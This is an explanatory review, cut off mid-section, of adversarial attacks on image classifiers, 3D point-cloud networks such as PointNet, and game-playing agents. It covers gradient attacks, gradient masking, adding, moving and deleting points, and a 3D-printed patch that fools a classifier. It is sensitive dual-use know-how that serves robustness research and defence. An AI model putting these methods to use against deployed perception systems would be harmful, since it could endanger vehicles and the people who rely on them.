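# Adversarial attacks on point-cloud models and on systems of learning agents

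## The attacks on image classifiers and the systems they were carried to

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a trained model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel, with high confidence, a picture it had labelled correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and most of the techniques researchers still use to produce it date from roughly the next five years.

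Researchers later applied those techniques to models that take inputs other than photographs. Some recognise objects in point clouds, which are sets of points in space sampled from the surfaces of objects. Others are agents, programs that have learned by trial and error to act in a world they share with other agents. The usual attack in both settings is an evasion attack, in which the attacker influences a trained model only through its inputs. A poisoning attack instead tampers with the training data.

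### Threat models

A claim of robustness depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and may change. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights. A grey-box attacker can run the model but cannot see the weights, and a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. These definitions vary between papers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge of the model's design and weights. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a study of game-playing agents, uses "black-box" for an attacker who may query the victim without limit.

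An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for this reason, papers proposing attacks tend to run targeted ones and papers proposing defences test against untargeted ones.

The size of the change needs a limit too, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture can change its label. For images, the limit is usually set on one of three distances. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images treated as lists of numbers, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to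 255. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used all three distances and cautioned that none is a perfect measure of how alike two pictures look to a person.

### Three ways to compute an attack

Training a classifier adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes it.

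The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a model with weights $\theta$ and a loss $L$, it sets

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, a step of 0.25 made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

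A linear model shows why such a crude method works. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If it has 100 inputs and every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5, the attacker can raise each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each shift adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to the score, so all 100 add 0.5. In general, shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in this way moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, far fewer than an ordinary photograph has, the same shift moves the score by 50. Random shifts mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the sign of each of the 100 shifts, the score typically moves by only about 0.05. Training on randomly perturbed digits therefore did little for Goodfellow and colleagues' network, which still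 misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images.

They concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, but this explanation is disputed. A typical network is linear in pieces, with a kink wherever two pieces meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, and that there are more kinks in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner had measured the score of the wrong class along the path from image to adversarial example and found it close to a straight line. The two results are compatible if the kinks are many and slight. The arithmetic of small shifts is sound either way, but it is less certain that this effect is the main reason deep networks are vulnerable.

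Projected gradient descent replaces the single step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point near the image and repeat

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ limit, this only requires clipping each pixel. The attack ended at nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starts around the same image, even though the loss surface has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would find much better peaks.

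The third attack turns the problem around. Carlini and Wagner fix no limit in advance and look for the smallest change that works, by minimising a distance and a misclassification loss together:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The term $f$ falls as the target's score rises relative to the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by a margin $\kappa$. A larger margin gives a more confident error. The constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ against the size of the change. In the paper's tests on digits, values of $c$ below 0.1 rarely produced a successful attack, while values above 1 always did but made larger changes than necessary, so the attack searches for the smallest value that works.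 Later papers often put the weight on the distance instead, which expresses the same trade-off. The choice of loss mattered more. The seven losses tested produced changes that differed in size by a factor of three, and cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, performed worst.

### Transfer and adversarial training

All three formulas need gradients, which an attacker without the weights cannot compute. But an adversarial example computed on one model tends to fool others trained for the same task, so the attacker can often use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, attacking that, and submitting the result to the real target. How well this works depends on how similar the two models are. Mądry and colleagues tested a hardened CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of projected gradient descent. Its accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients,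 64.2% when the gradients came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a version without the hardening.

The hardening in question was adversarial training, which means training the model on attacks generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

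The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, the trainer runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images and then updates the weights using the altered images.

The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with the one-step method and cut their network's error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large $\varepsilon$ overfitted to one-step attacks and had no resistance to iterated ones. Their own CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a twenty-step white-box attack. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness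 lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) builds on it and reports a modest loss of clean accuracy. One recent defence in its comparison scores 86.4% on clean CIFAR-10 images and between 48% and 60% under attack, depending on the attack. Researchers now test image models mainly with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking built on AutoAttack, lists 98 robust models for the usual CIFAR-10 setting, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

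### Defences that only hide the gradient

Unlike adversarial training, which changes what the model computes, many other defences only made the gradient useless to the attacker, an effect called gradient masking. The clearest example is defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that distillation had made the inputs to the network's final step so large that standard attacks failed. After they scaled these inputs back down and made two other minor changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

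Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. Of nine defences accepted at one leading conference that year, seven depended on gradients that were broken, random or vanishingly small. New attacks beat six of the seven completely and the other partly. The workarounds were simple. If a defence cleans the image with an operation that has no usable gradient, the attacker runs that operation as normal in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Adversarial training was one of the methods that did not rely on masking, and Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks.

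Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that anyone can check for: one-step attacks do better than iterated ones, black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient methods find none, or an attack fails even when it may change the image without limit. The last is a symptom because an attacker with no limit can always succeed.

A defence has to be tested against adaptive attacks designed for it; running an old adaptive attack against a new defence is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with some adaptive evaluation, and used only known tools to substantially reduce the accuracy of every one. They argued that such attacks cannot be automated, because each needs tuning to its defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that claim in *AutoAdvExBench* with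 agents built on language models. They also counted over thirty published image defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. The best agent of early 2025 broke 21% of 51 real implementations; another broke 75% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of the real ones. Those agents ran on models that are now several generations old, so current agents may do better.

### Point clouds and the networks that classify them

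A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates. In vehicles and robots it usually comes from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Much of the research on attacks uses cleaner data. For *3D ShapeNets*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) collected computer-drawn models of everyday objects from the web, paid workers to check the category labels, and manually deleted stray items such as floors and bystanders. ModelNet40, a subset of that collection, has 12,311 models in 40 categories, such as airplanes, chairs and lamps. Researchers typically sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model. The resulting clouds cover an object from all sides, whereas a real scan covers only the side facing the sensor.

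The order in which a file lists the points carries no meaning, so a classifier should give the same answer for any order. PointNet, the network that Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) presented in *PointNet*, achieves this with a design that *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) condenses to one line:

$$f(X) = \rho\Big(\max_{x \in X} \phi(x)\Big)$$

The same small network $\phi$ separately turns each point's coordinates into a list of features, 1,024 in the standard version. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. A second network, $\rho$, turns these values into class scores. The full PointNet, which also has parts that align the cloud, classified 89.2% of ModelNet40's test shapes correctly.

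Most points have no effect on PointNet's output, because a point matters only if it supplies the largest value of at least one feature. Qi and colleagues call the points that do so critical points. There can be no more of them than there are features, and in pictures they roughly trace the skeleton of the object. Deleting all the other points does not change the output, and neither does adding points that exceed none of the existing maximums. This makes PointNet very tolerant of accidental damage. With half the points missing at random, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points, while that of VoxNet, an earlier network that divides space into small cubes, fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. Random loss is a mild test, however, because an attacker who knows which points are critical can delete those instead.

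A classifier names a single object, but a vehicle needs an object detector, which takes a whole scene and places a box around each car or pedestrian, with a confidence for each box. The usual score is average precision, from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object's box enough; Qi and colleagues, testing on furniture in scanned rooms, required the shared volume to be half of the combined volume. The score averages the share of boxes that are correct as the detector lowers its confidence threshold and finds more of the real objects. An attacker can lower the score by hiding a real car or by making the detector report one that isn't there. High scores are hard to achieve even without an attack. PointNet averaged 24.2 over four kinds of furniture, and the previous best method averaged 18.2.

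### Agents in a shared world

At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as the positions of its own joints and its opponent's, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on the observation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the agent earns more reward over time.

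A Markov game is the standard description of several agents acting at once. For two players, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each, and a rule that gives the probability of every next state from only the current state and both players' actions. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. A common way to train agents for zero-sum games is self-play, in which an agent practises against copies or earlier versions of itself. Gleave and colleagues experimented on simulated humanoid robots that had learned through self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker, over 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Self-play supplies an opponent that improves along with the learner, but all of those opponents come from the same training process, so it may not prepare an agent for an opponent that behaves quite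 differently.

### What breaks in the move

An image has a fixed grid, and an attacker changes the pixels' brightness but not their positions, so the original and altered images can be compared value by value. A point cloud has no such grid, and an attacker can move, add or delete points. Once the two clouds differ in the number of points, as Naderi and Bajić explain, the L0, L2 and L∞ distances no longer apply, and researchers need measures that match each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. Deletion also has no ordinary gradient, because a gradient gives the effect of moving a point slightly, and deletion is a discrete change.

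Even simply moving points differs from changing pixel values. The sign step can move each point in only eight diagonal directions, so *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) rescales the gradient instead, which lets a point move in any direction. The paper also notes that the changes are easier to see than in images, because a displaced point stands out from its original surface. Image networks usually pool over small windows, such as two pixels by two, while a point-cloud network pools over all 1,024 points at once. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) identifies this pooling step as decisive for how well adversarial training works on point clouds.

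The first attacks on trained agents altered the pixels of their observations. Gleave and colleagues object that real attackers rarely have that access. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's data feed, but cannot edit anyone else's orders. Such attackers can influence the victim's input only through their own behaviour, which affects it through the physics or rules of the shared world, often several steps later. Without the victim's weights, an attacker has no gradient to follow through those steps and has to learn what works by trial and error, for instance by training an opponent against the victim. Groups that exchange messages are the main exception to this limited access, since a dishonest member writes part of the others' input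 directly.

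## Moving, adding and removing points to fool a shape classifier

An attacker can change a point cloud by moving, adding or deleting points. Researchers still sort attacks this way, and moving points has received the most attention, according to *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026). Most of the experiments are white-box attacks on classifiers trained on ModelNet40. Researchers usually scale each object to fit inside a ball of radius 1, so a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of that radius.

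PointNet's max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so adding a point can raise some of these values but not lower any, and deleting a point can lower some but not raise any. Moving a point can raise some values and lower others. This is strictly true only of PointNet without its alignment networks, because those networks can change every point's features when a single point changes.

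### Moving points

Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack. For a cloud $x$ and a class $t$ that the attacker wants, they look for a cloud $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') + \lambda D(x, x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; 0\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is again the raw score for class $i$. The margin is zero here, so once the target class has the highest score, the attack only shrinks the distance $D$. When the attack only moves points, each point has a known starting position, so $D$ can be the ordinary L2 distance. The attack tries ten values of the weight $\lambda$ by binary search and keeps the smallest change that worked.

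The test used 25 objects from each of ModelNet40's ten largest classes. The attack tried to make the classifier mistake each object for each of the other nine classes in turn, and all 2,250 attempts succeeded. The L2 distance for the whole cloud averaged 0.30, which would be less than 0.01 per point if all 1,024 points had moved equally far. About 80% of the points moved less than 0.005, and most of the others moved no more than 0.03.

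Liu and colleagues took the cheaper route of following the gradient for one step or ten. They compared three ways of scaling the step. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole cloud and $g_p$ for the part of it that belongs to point $p$:

$$p' = p + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_p), \qquad p' = p + \varepsilon \frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|_2}, \qquad p' = p + \varepsilon \frac{g_p}{\|g\|_2}$$

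The sign step on the left treats each coordinate separately, so it can move points in only a few diagonal directions, which made it the least interesting of the three. The middle formula scales the step for each point separately. It moves every point with a nonzero gradient the same distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the classifier's loss fastest, so the whole surface becomes a little rough but no point sticks out. The formula on the right divides by the length of the gradient for the whole cloud, so points with small gradients hardly move, while a few with large gradients can land visibly far from the object. In preliminary tests, the three had similar success rates when iterated, and Liu and colleagues continued with the last two.

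Points that supply none of PointNet's maximums have no gradient, so a one-step attack leaves them in place. The reported distances give a rough estimate of how many points do move. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, moving all 1,024 points would give an L2 distance of 1.6. The one-step attack averaged 1.2, which corresponds to about 580 moving points.

Two further variants keep the altered cloud closer to the original shape. Clipping limits each point's shift to the average distance between neighbouring points in the clean cloud, which prevents large strays. Projection is stricter and requires the mesh of triangles from which the points came. It returns each moved point to the plane of its own triangle,

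$$p'' = p' - n\,\big(n \cdot (p' - t_1)\big)$$

where $n$ is the triangle's unit normal and $t_1$ one of its corners, and then pulls the point back to the triangle's edge if it has slid past it. The object's surface stays exactly as it was. Only the density of the points on it changes.

Liu and colleagues also adapted an older image attack to move one point at a time. In each of ten rounds, the attack selects the point that most influences the scores and shifts it by 0.5 along every axis, a total distance of 0.87, which is nearly the radius of the ball.

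The table shows the share of correctly classified objects that each untargeted attack caused the network to misclassify. PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, applies the same design to small neighbourhoods of points and then to groups of neighbourhoods. The two right-hand columns are for networks trained on only 16 classes, hand-picked for their distinct shapes.

| Attack | PointNet, 40 classes | PointNet++, 40 classes | PointNet, 16 classes | PointNet++, 16 classes |
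|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled by whole cloud, one step | 58.8% | 36.5% | 39.8% | 36.1% |
| Scaled by whole cloud, ten steps | 90.1% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 92.2% |
| The same, clipped | 77.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 70.6% |
| The same, projected onto the surface | 26.0% | 24.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Scaled point by point, one step | 40.0% | 31.0% | 14.1% | 24.7% |
| Scaled point by point, ten steps | 88.1% | 96.6% | 64.5% | 91.6% |
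| One point at a time | 56.4% | 9.8% | 40.9% | 2.5% |

Most of the ten-step attacks fooled PointNet++ more often than PointNet, although PointNet++ is the more elaborate network. PointNet++ resisted the one-step attacks better on the 40-class dataset, and it resisted the attack that makes a few large jumps far better on both datasets. Liu and colleagues suspect that it can ignore such jumps because it groups points by neighbourhood.

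Keeping the points on the surface reduced the attack's success rate the most, from 90.1% to 26.0% on PointNet. Larger steps raised it only to between 30% and 40%. Even 26.0% may overstate the attack's effectiveness, because ModelNet40 contains pairs of classes, such as chairs and stools, that people can hardly tell apart. With 16 distinct classes, the same attack succeeded 4.3% of the time, so many of its successes on the full set were probably confusions between near-identical categories. The clipped attack is better evidence that small changes can fool PointNet, since it still succeeded on 45.2% of shapes from the distinct classes.

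Gradient steps can also make a classifier predict a class the attacker has chosen. With a step five times as large, the ten-step attack on the 16-class PointNet succeeded for 79.6% of its targets, and the network's average confidence in the wrong answer was 97.0%. These networks had no defence, and adding simple filters that discard stray points made most of the attacks far less effective.

### Measuring the distance to an added point

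An added point has no original position to compare it with, so Xiang and colleagues measured its distance from the nearest point of the original cloud. For the original points $S$ and the added points $S'$, they used two measures:

$$D_H = \max_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \|x-y\|_2^2, \qquad D_C = \frac{1}{|S'|} \sum_{y \in S'} \min_{x \in S} \|x-y\|_2^2$$

Both measures use the squared distance from each added point to the nearest original point. The Hausdorff distance $D_H$ is the largest of these values, and the Chamfer measure $D_C$ is their average.

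Suppose an attacker adds ten points, nine of them 0.05 from the surface and one 0.3 from it. The squared distances are 0.0025 for each of the nine and 0.09 for the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these, 0.09, and the Chamfer measure is their mean, (9 × 0.0025 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.01125.

The two measures favor different attacks. Once one point is 0.05 away, any number of others can be equally far away without increasing the Hausdorff distance, but a single point at 0.3 increases it greatly. Under Chamfer, that single point adds as much as 36 points at 0.05, so an attack that would otherwise need many nearby points may do better with one distant one.

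Definitions differ between papers, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Naderi and Bajić define the Chamfer distance as a sum of squared distances over both clouds. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, average the unsquared distances from each cloud to the other and take the larger average. Each average covers every point in the cloud, including unchanged ones. If the ten points of the example join a cloud of 1,024, the Hausdorff distance by this definition is 0.3 and the Chamfer distance is about 0.0007.

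### Adding points

A new point could go anywhere in space, which leaves too many positions to search. Xiang and colleagues therefore start from existing points, in a procedure they call initialise-and-shift. The attacker copies some of the object's points and places each copy exactly on its original. Duplicates don't affect the output under max pooling, so the prediction is unchanged at the start. The optimiser then shifts only the copies to reduce the same objective as before, using Hausdorff or Chamfer distance. Copies that end up more than 0.01 away count as added points, and the attacker can discard those that barely moved.

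Xiang and colleagues copy critical points, the ones that supply PointNet's maximums, because a new point near one of them is more likely to exceed an existing maximum and change the prediction. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) describes a simpler version that starts from random positions and limits the number of new points and their Chamfer distance.

Adding scattered points made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class in all 2,250 attacks. Attacks that minimised the Hausdorff distance added 88 points on average, and the farthest was 0.18 from the object. Those that minimised the Chamfer distance added only 51 on average, but the farthest was 0.42 away. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the Hausdorff version is less noticeable even though it uses more points.

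They also acknowledged that nobody knew how to make dozens of separate points hover around a real object. A more plausible attacker would attach one or a few compact things to the object or hold them near it. To model this, the attack may add one to three clusters $S_1, \dots, S_m$ to the original object $S_0$, and the objective becomes

$$\min \; f(x') + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big( D_{\mathrm{far}}(S_i) + \mu D_C(S_0, S_i) \big)$$

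$D_{\mathrm{far}}$ is the largest distance between any two points in a cluster. Reducing it squeezes the cluster into a small ball, while the Chamfer term pulls the ball towards the object.

Compact clusters need better starting positions than scattered points do, because the optimiser tends to leave points near where they started. The attack therefore looks for promising positions in the target class, taking eight objects and, from each, the 32 critical points that supply the most features, for a total of 256. DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. The attack keeps the largest one, two or three groups, gives each 32 points, and places them around the object under attack. The optimiser then adjusts their shape and position.

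On average, attacks with three clusters succeeded 99.3% of the time, those with two 98.2% and those with one 78.8%. Success varied widely between classes. For the hardest pairing of true and target class, three clusters succeeded 80% of the time and a single cluster 4%. Attacks with fewer clusters also needed larger ones. The average width was 0.18 with three clusters, 0.31 with two and 0.54 with one. A single cluster was therefore conspicuous, since its width was more than half the radius of the ball that holds the whole object.

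Xiang and colleagues adapted the same method to add miniature objects. They shrank an airplane to three-tenths of its size, sampled 64 points from it, and put copies at the centres of the groups that DBSCAN had found. They replaced the objective's penalty on width with a penalty for deforming the airplane. They imagined an attacker flying several tiny drones around an object. The attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time with three airplanes, 93.8% with two and 54.6% with one. These rates are lower than those for the balls because the optimiser has less freedom to shape the points.

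### Removing points

Xiang and colleagues did not let their attacker delete points, so that the cloud would still cover the object. But real scans lose points whenever something blocks the view of the object. PointNet tolerates random losses well, so the question is how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing which points to remove.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define a point's contribution as the rise in the loss when that point is missing. Finding the most damaging set of points would mean running the network with every possible combination deleted, and there are far too many to test. A gradient would avoid this search, but deletion has no gradient, so they replace it with sliding the point towards the centre of the object, which does have one.

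The idea is that the outer points determine the shape. When all clouds have the same centre, a point there doesn't help distinguish a lamp from a chair, so moving a point to the centre should have much the same effect as deleting it. To check this, Zheng and colleagues deleted 100 of the 1,024 points from each of thousands of clouds, and moved the same points to the centre in copies of those clouds. PointNet gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of the pairs.

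If $c$ is the centre, computed as the median of each coordinate so that strays do not distort it, and $r_i$ is the distance of point $x_i$ from it, then the slope of the loss along the line from the centre and the point's saliency score are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \nabla_{x_i} L \cdot \frac{x_i - c}{r_i}, \qquad s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} \, r_i^{\,1+\alpha}$$

A point gets a high score if it is far from the center and moving it inward raises the loss steeply. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the distance counts. Zheng and colleagues set it to 1, so if two points have the same slope and one is twice as far from the center, that one scores four times as high. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all the points.

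Deleting points makes the scores outdated, because another point may become important in place of a deleted one. The attack therefore deletes only the five highest-scoring points, computes new scores for the rest, and repeats, so removing 200 points takes 40 rounds.

Zheng and colleagues used saliency scores to choose which 200 of 1,024 points to delete, and PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 fell to 44.3%. Deleting 200 points at random left accuracy at 87.7%, and repeatedly deleting the points that supplied the most maximums in the pooling step reduced it to 58.1%. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, offer a likely reason why the last method was less effective than saliency scores, which is that a point can survive the pooling step without contributing much to the decision, since several more layers follow. Saliency scores take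 those layers into account because they are computed from a gradient that passes through them.

The same attack reduced the accuracy of PointNet++ to 58.5% and that of DGCNN, a network that computes features from each point and its nearest neighbours, to 64.2%. Zheng and colleagues think that networks with more information about local structure can compensate better for missing parts. Deleting the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%, but this has limited practical use because computing the scores requires the correct label.

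It is unclear whether the network was fooled in some of these successes. The deleted points tend to come from one recognisable part, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues remark that people also mistake several of the damaged clouds for other objects. If a person would no longer call the object a lamp either, the original label may no longer be correct. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) uses saliency-based dropping as its removal attack and limits the number of deleted points to keep the damage hard to notice.

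The algorithm in Wicker and Kwiatkowska's *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting* (2019) deletes critical points in order of importance, skipping any whose removal would increase the network's confidence in the correct class. As soon as the network misclassifies the shape, the algorithm restores every deleted point that the error does not depend on, which keeps the change small. In one example, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made the network classify a man in a winter coat as a plant.

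The algorithm ran for up to five seconds on each of 200 ModelNet40 objects. If only errors that required deleting at most a quarter of the points are counted, PointNet's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 17.9%. Deleting a random quarter of the points left it at 79.4%. The accuracy of VoxNet, the cube-based network, fell to 0% with at most 6.5% of its input removed. About a quarter of each object's points were critical for PointNet, but deleting that many did not reduce its accuracy to zero, because each time a point is deleted, another becomes critical.

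Wicker and Kwiatkowska proved that the algorithm finds the smallest possible deletion if it tries the critical points in every order. Five seconds is far too short for that, so a longer search might lower accuracy below the measured values.

An attacker who can see PointNet's exact output scores can find its critical points without the weights, by deleting one point at a time and checking whether the scores change. On objects cut from the LiDAR scans in KITTI, a collection of recordings from a car, this version did exactly as much damage as the white-box one but took 24 seconds per object instead of 5. Both versions did less damage on KITTI, where removing up to a quarter of the points lowered PointNet's accuracy from 73.0% to 49.5% on the easier task of telling cars, trucks and other objects apart.

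### How few points are enough

Most attacks that move points move nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues instead searched for the fewest that would do. They give each point a switch $a_i$, which is 1 if the attack moves the point and 0 if not, and a shift $e_i$, so that $p'_i = p_i + a_i e_i$. The attack then solves

$$\min_{a, e} \; \lambda_1 \|a\|_0 + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + h(P')$$

The first term counts the switches that are on, $D$ is the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance, and $h$ stays above zero as long as the correct class has the highest probability. The count has no useful gradient, and the exact problem is intractable in general. Kim and colleagues therefore let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and penalise the sum instead of the count. This standard substitution drives many of the values to exactly zero. Each switch starts at random very near 0 or very near 1, and any that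 finishes above zero counts as on.

The same formula covers added points. The attacker duplicates some points, fixes the originals' switches at zero, and runs the optimiser to select which duplicates to use.

The attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of the ModelNet40 objects, moving 36 of the 1,024 points on average. Adding points worked about as well, with 89.0% success and 38 points. About half of the chosen points were critical points and about 80% were at or near one, although the search started at random. DGCNN was the hardest network to fool, with 62.2% success and 107 points. Results were similar on ScanObjectNN, a set of scans of real indoor objects, where the attack fooled PointNet 91.7% of the time with 34 points.

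Kim and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods should be read with caution. They reran Xiang and colleagues' attack in an untargeted version, which should be easier, but it succeeded only 85.9% of the time, against 100% in the original targeted tests. The most likely explanation is that they ran a shorter or less carefully tuned search. An attack on the critical points chosen by Wicker and Kwiatkowska's method succeeded only 19.0% of the time, but Kim and colleagues moved those points instead of deleting them, so the figure does not measure how well deletion works.

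At the extreme, an attack moves only one point. Tan and Kotthaus chose the point with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each point's contribution by adding up gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. They then moved it until the prediction changed, adding random noise whenever the search stalled. This fooled PointNet for 98.7% of objects, PointNet++ for 99.1% and DGCNN for 90.9%.

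The point had to move a long way, however. In clouds whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, the average Hausdorff distance (unsquared here) was about 0.85 for PointNet and 16 for PointNet++. The result shows that the networks' output can depend on a single point, but a point that far outside the object is easy to spot and remove.

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, reduced this trade-off by choosing points for their joint effect. Earlier methods treated each point's influence as independent. Theirs takes the 256 points with the largest gradients and builds a set from them one point at a time. It adds a point only if the loss that the attack tries to lower remains convex in the positions of the whole set, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. The loss for a blend of several moves is then below the average of the losses for the separate moves, so the moves work better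 together. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but convexity gives it in this direction, which is also the one that helps an attacker minimise the loss.) Testing one candidate at a time avoids computing how every pair of points interacts, which cut the running time on PointNet from 88 seconds to 12.

The attack succeeded on every object, moving 34 points on average for PointNet and 62 for DGCNN. Newer designs did no better, with 52 points for Point Transformer and 49 for Mamba3D. When Tang and colleagues limited the attack on PointNet to two points, it still succeeded 87.8% of the time, and 98.0% with five. Moving fewer points required larger shifts, and the Hausdorff distance was 19 times as large with two points as with about thirty. Part of the advantage over Kim and colleagues' attack may come from running more steps, since the new attack ran ten rounds of 500 steps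 and the older one ran 250 in total.

An attacker could also move a few neighbouring points on a solid object. Tang and colleagues restricted the attack to points that lie close together, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch, and stuck it to a printed copy of the object. In a demonstration on a handful of objects, PointNet correctly classified scans of the unpatched copies but misclassified scans of the patched ones.

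## Making altered shapes look natural and fool unseen models

Early attacks on point clouds often left stray points hovering off the object, which a person can see and a simple filter can delete. They also often failed on models other than the one the attacker had used to compute them.

Stray points are easy to see in a point cloud because it lacks the texture and shading that hide faint noise in a photograph. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that people judge a cloud's shape mostly from its depth and outline, so they notice spikes on the outline. Naderi and Bajić suggest the opposite, that people may miss changes to point clouds because they are less used to looking at them. Most later attacks are still designed to remove the spikes.

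### Keeping the surface smooth

GeoA3, the attack that Wen and colleagues built, penalises changes in how curved the surface is around each point. It estimates the curvature at a point $p$ from its 16 nearest neighbours:

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{q \in N(p)} \left| \frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2} \cdot n_p \right|$$

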